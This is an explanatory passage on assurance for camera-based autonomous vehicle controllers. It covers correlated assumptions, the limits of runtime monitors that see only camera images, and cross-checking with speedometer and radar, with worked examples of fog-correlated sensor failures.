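Dependence between assumptions matters much more when a proof needs only one of two assumptions to hold, for example that at least one of two sensors is accurate, than when it needs both. With confidences of 95% and 98%, the probability that both assumptions fail is 0.1% if they are independent, but can be as high as 2% if they are not. Ruchkin and colleagues treat the assumptions as conditionally independent, and mention copulas, functions that describe how variables depend on each other, as a way to relax this condition.

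### Why a monitor needs different information

A monitor that receives only the controller's camera images, like the controller itself, cannot distinguish situations that produce the same image. Suppose fog makes an obstacle at 26 m look exactly like an obstacle at 30 m in clear air. If the controller estimates 30 m in both cases, its error is 4 m in the fog and zero in clear air, but the monitor raises an alarm with the same probability in both. To catch every dangerous case, it must also stop the car in every harmless case that looks the same.

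A monitor's detection rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most the total variation distance between the distributions of images it sees in dangerous and harmless cases. This distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. If the distance is 0.1 and the monitor raises false alarms in 1% of harmless cases, it detects at most 11% of dangerous ones.

Such a monitor is still useful when the image shows that something is wrong. It can recognise the white frame from the taxiing example, although it can't tell which side of the runway the aircraft is on. It may also recognise thick fog. The dangerous images are those that look normal but lead to a wrong estimate.

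A monitor can detect some of these errors by comparing the change in estimated distance between successive images with the speedometer reading. At 20 m/s, the distance should fall by 1 m per frame. If every estimate is 10% too long, the estimated distance falls by 1.1 m per frame, and the discrepancy reaches 2 m after 20 frames. But if every estimate is 4 m too long, the estimated distance still falls by 1 m per frame, so the monitor doesn't detect the error.

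A radar that measures the distance independently can reveal the constant error. Suppose the camera is accurate to within 2 m and the radar to within 1 m. Their readings can then differ by at most 3 m. If the camera gives 30 m and the radar 26 m, at least one of the error bounds is wrong. The comparison can still miss a violation. If the camera's estimate is 3.5 m too long and the radar's is 1 m too long, they differ by only 2.5 m.

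The car can also use the radar without deciding which sensor is wrong, by always acting on the shorter of the two measured distances. If either sensor is within its error bound, this distance is at most 2 m too long, so the braking threshold of 28.2 m remains safe. The proof then needs at least one of the two sensors to be accurate, rather than the camera specifically. However, the car may brake unnecessarily when either sensor underestimates the distance to an obstacle.

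How much a second sensor reduces the risk depends on whether the two sensors fail together. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if two components each fail at most once in n cases and their failures are independent, both fail together at most once in n² cases. Two sensors that each miss one obstacle in 1,000 would then both miss one obstacle in a million.

But suppose it is foggy in 1% of cases, and each sensor misses 9% of obstacles in fog and 0.01% otherwise. Each sensor still misses about one in 1,000 obstacles overall. Even if their misses are independent within each kind of weather, both miss the same obstacle about 81 times in a million. A second camera beside the first would have this problem in fog. Radar is much less sensitive to fog, but the engineer still has to measure how often both sensors miss the same obstacle, because that rate can't be calculated from their separate failure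 rates.
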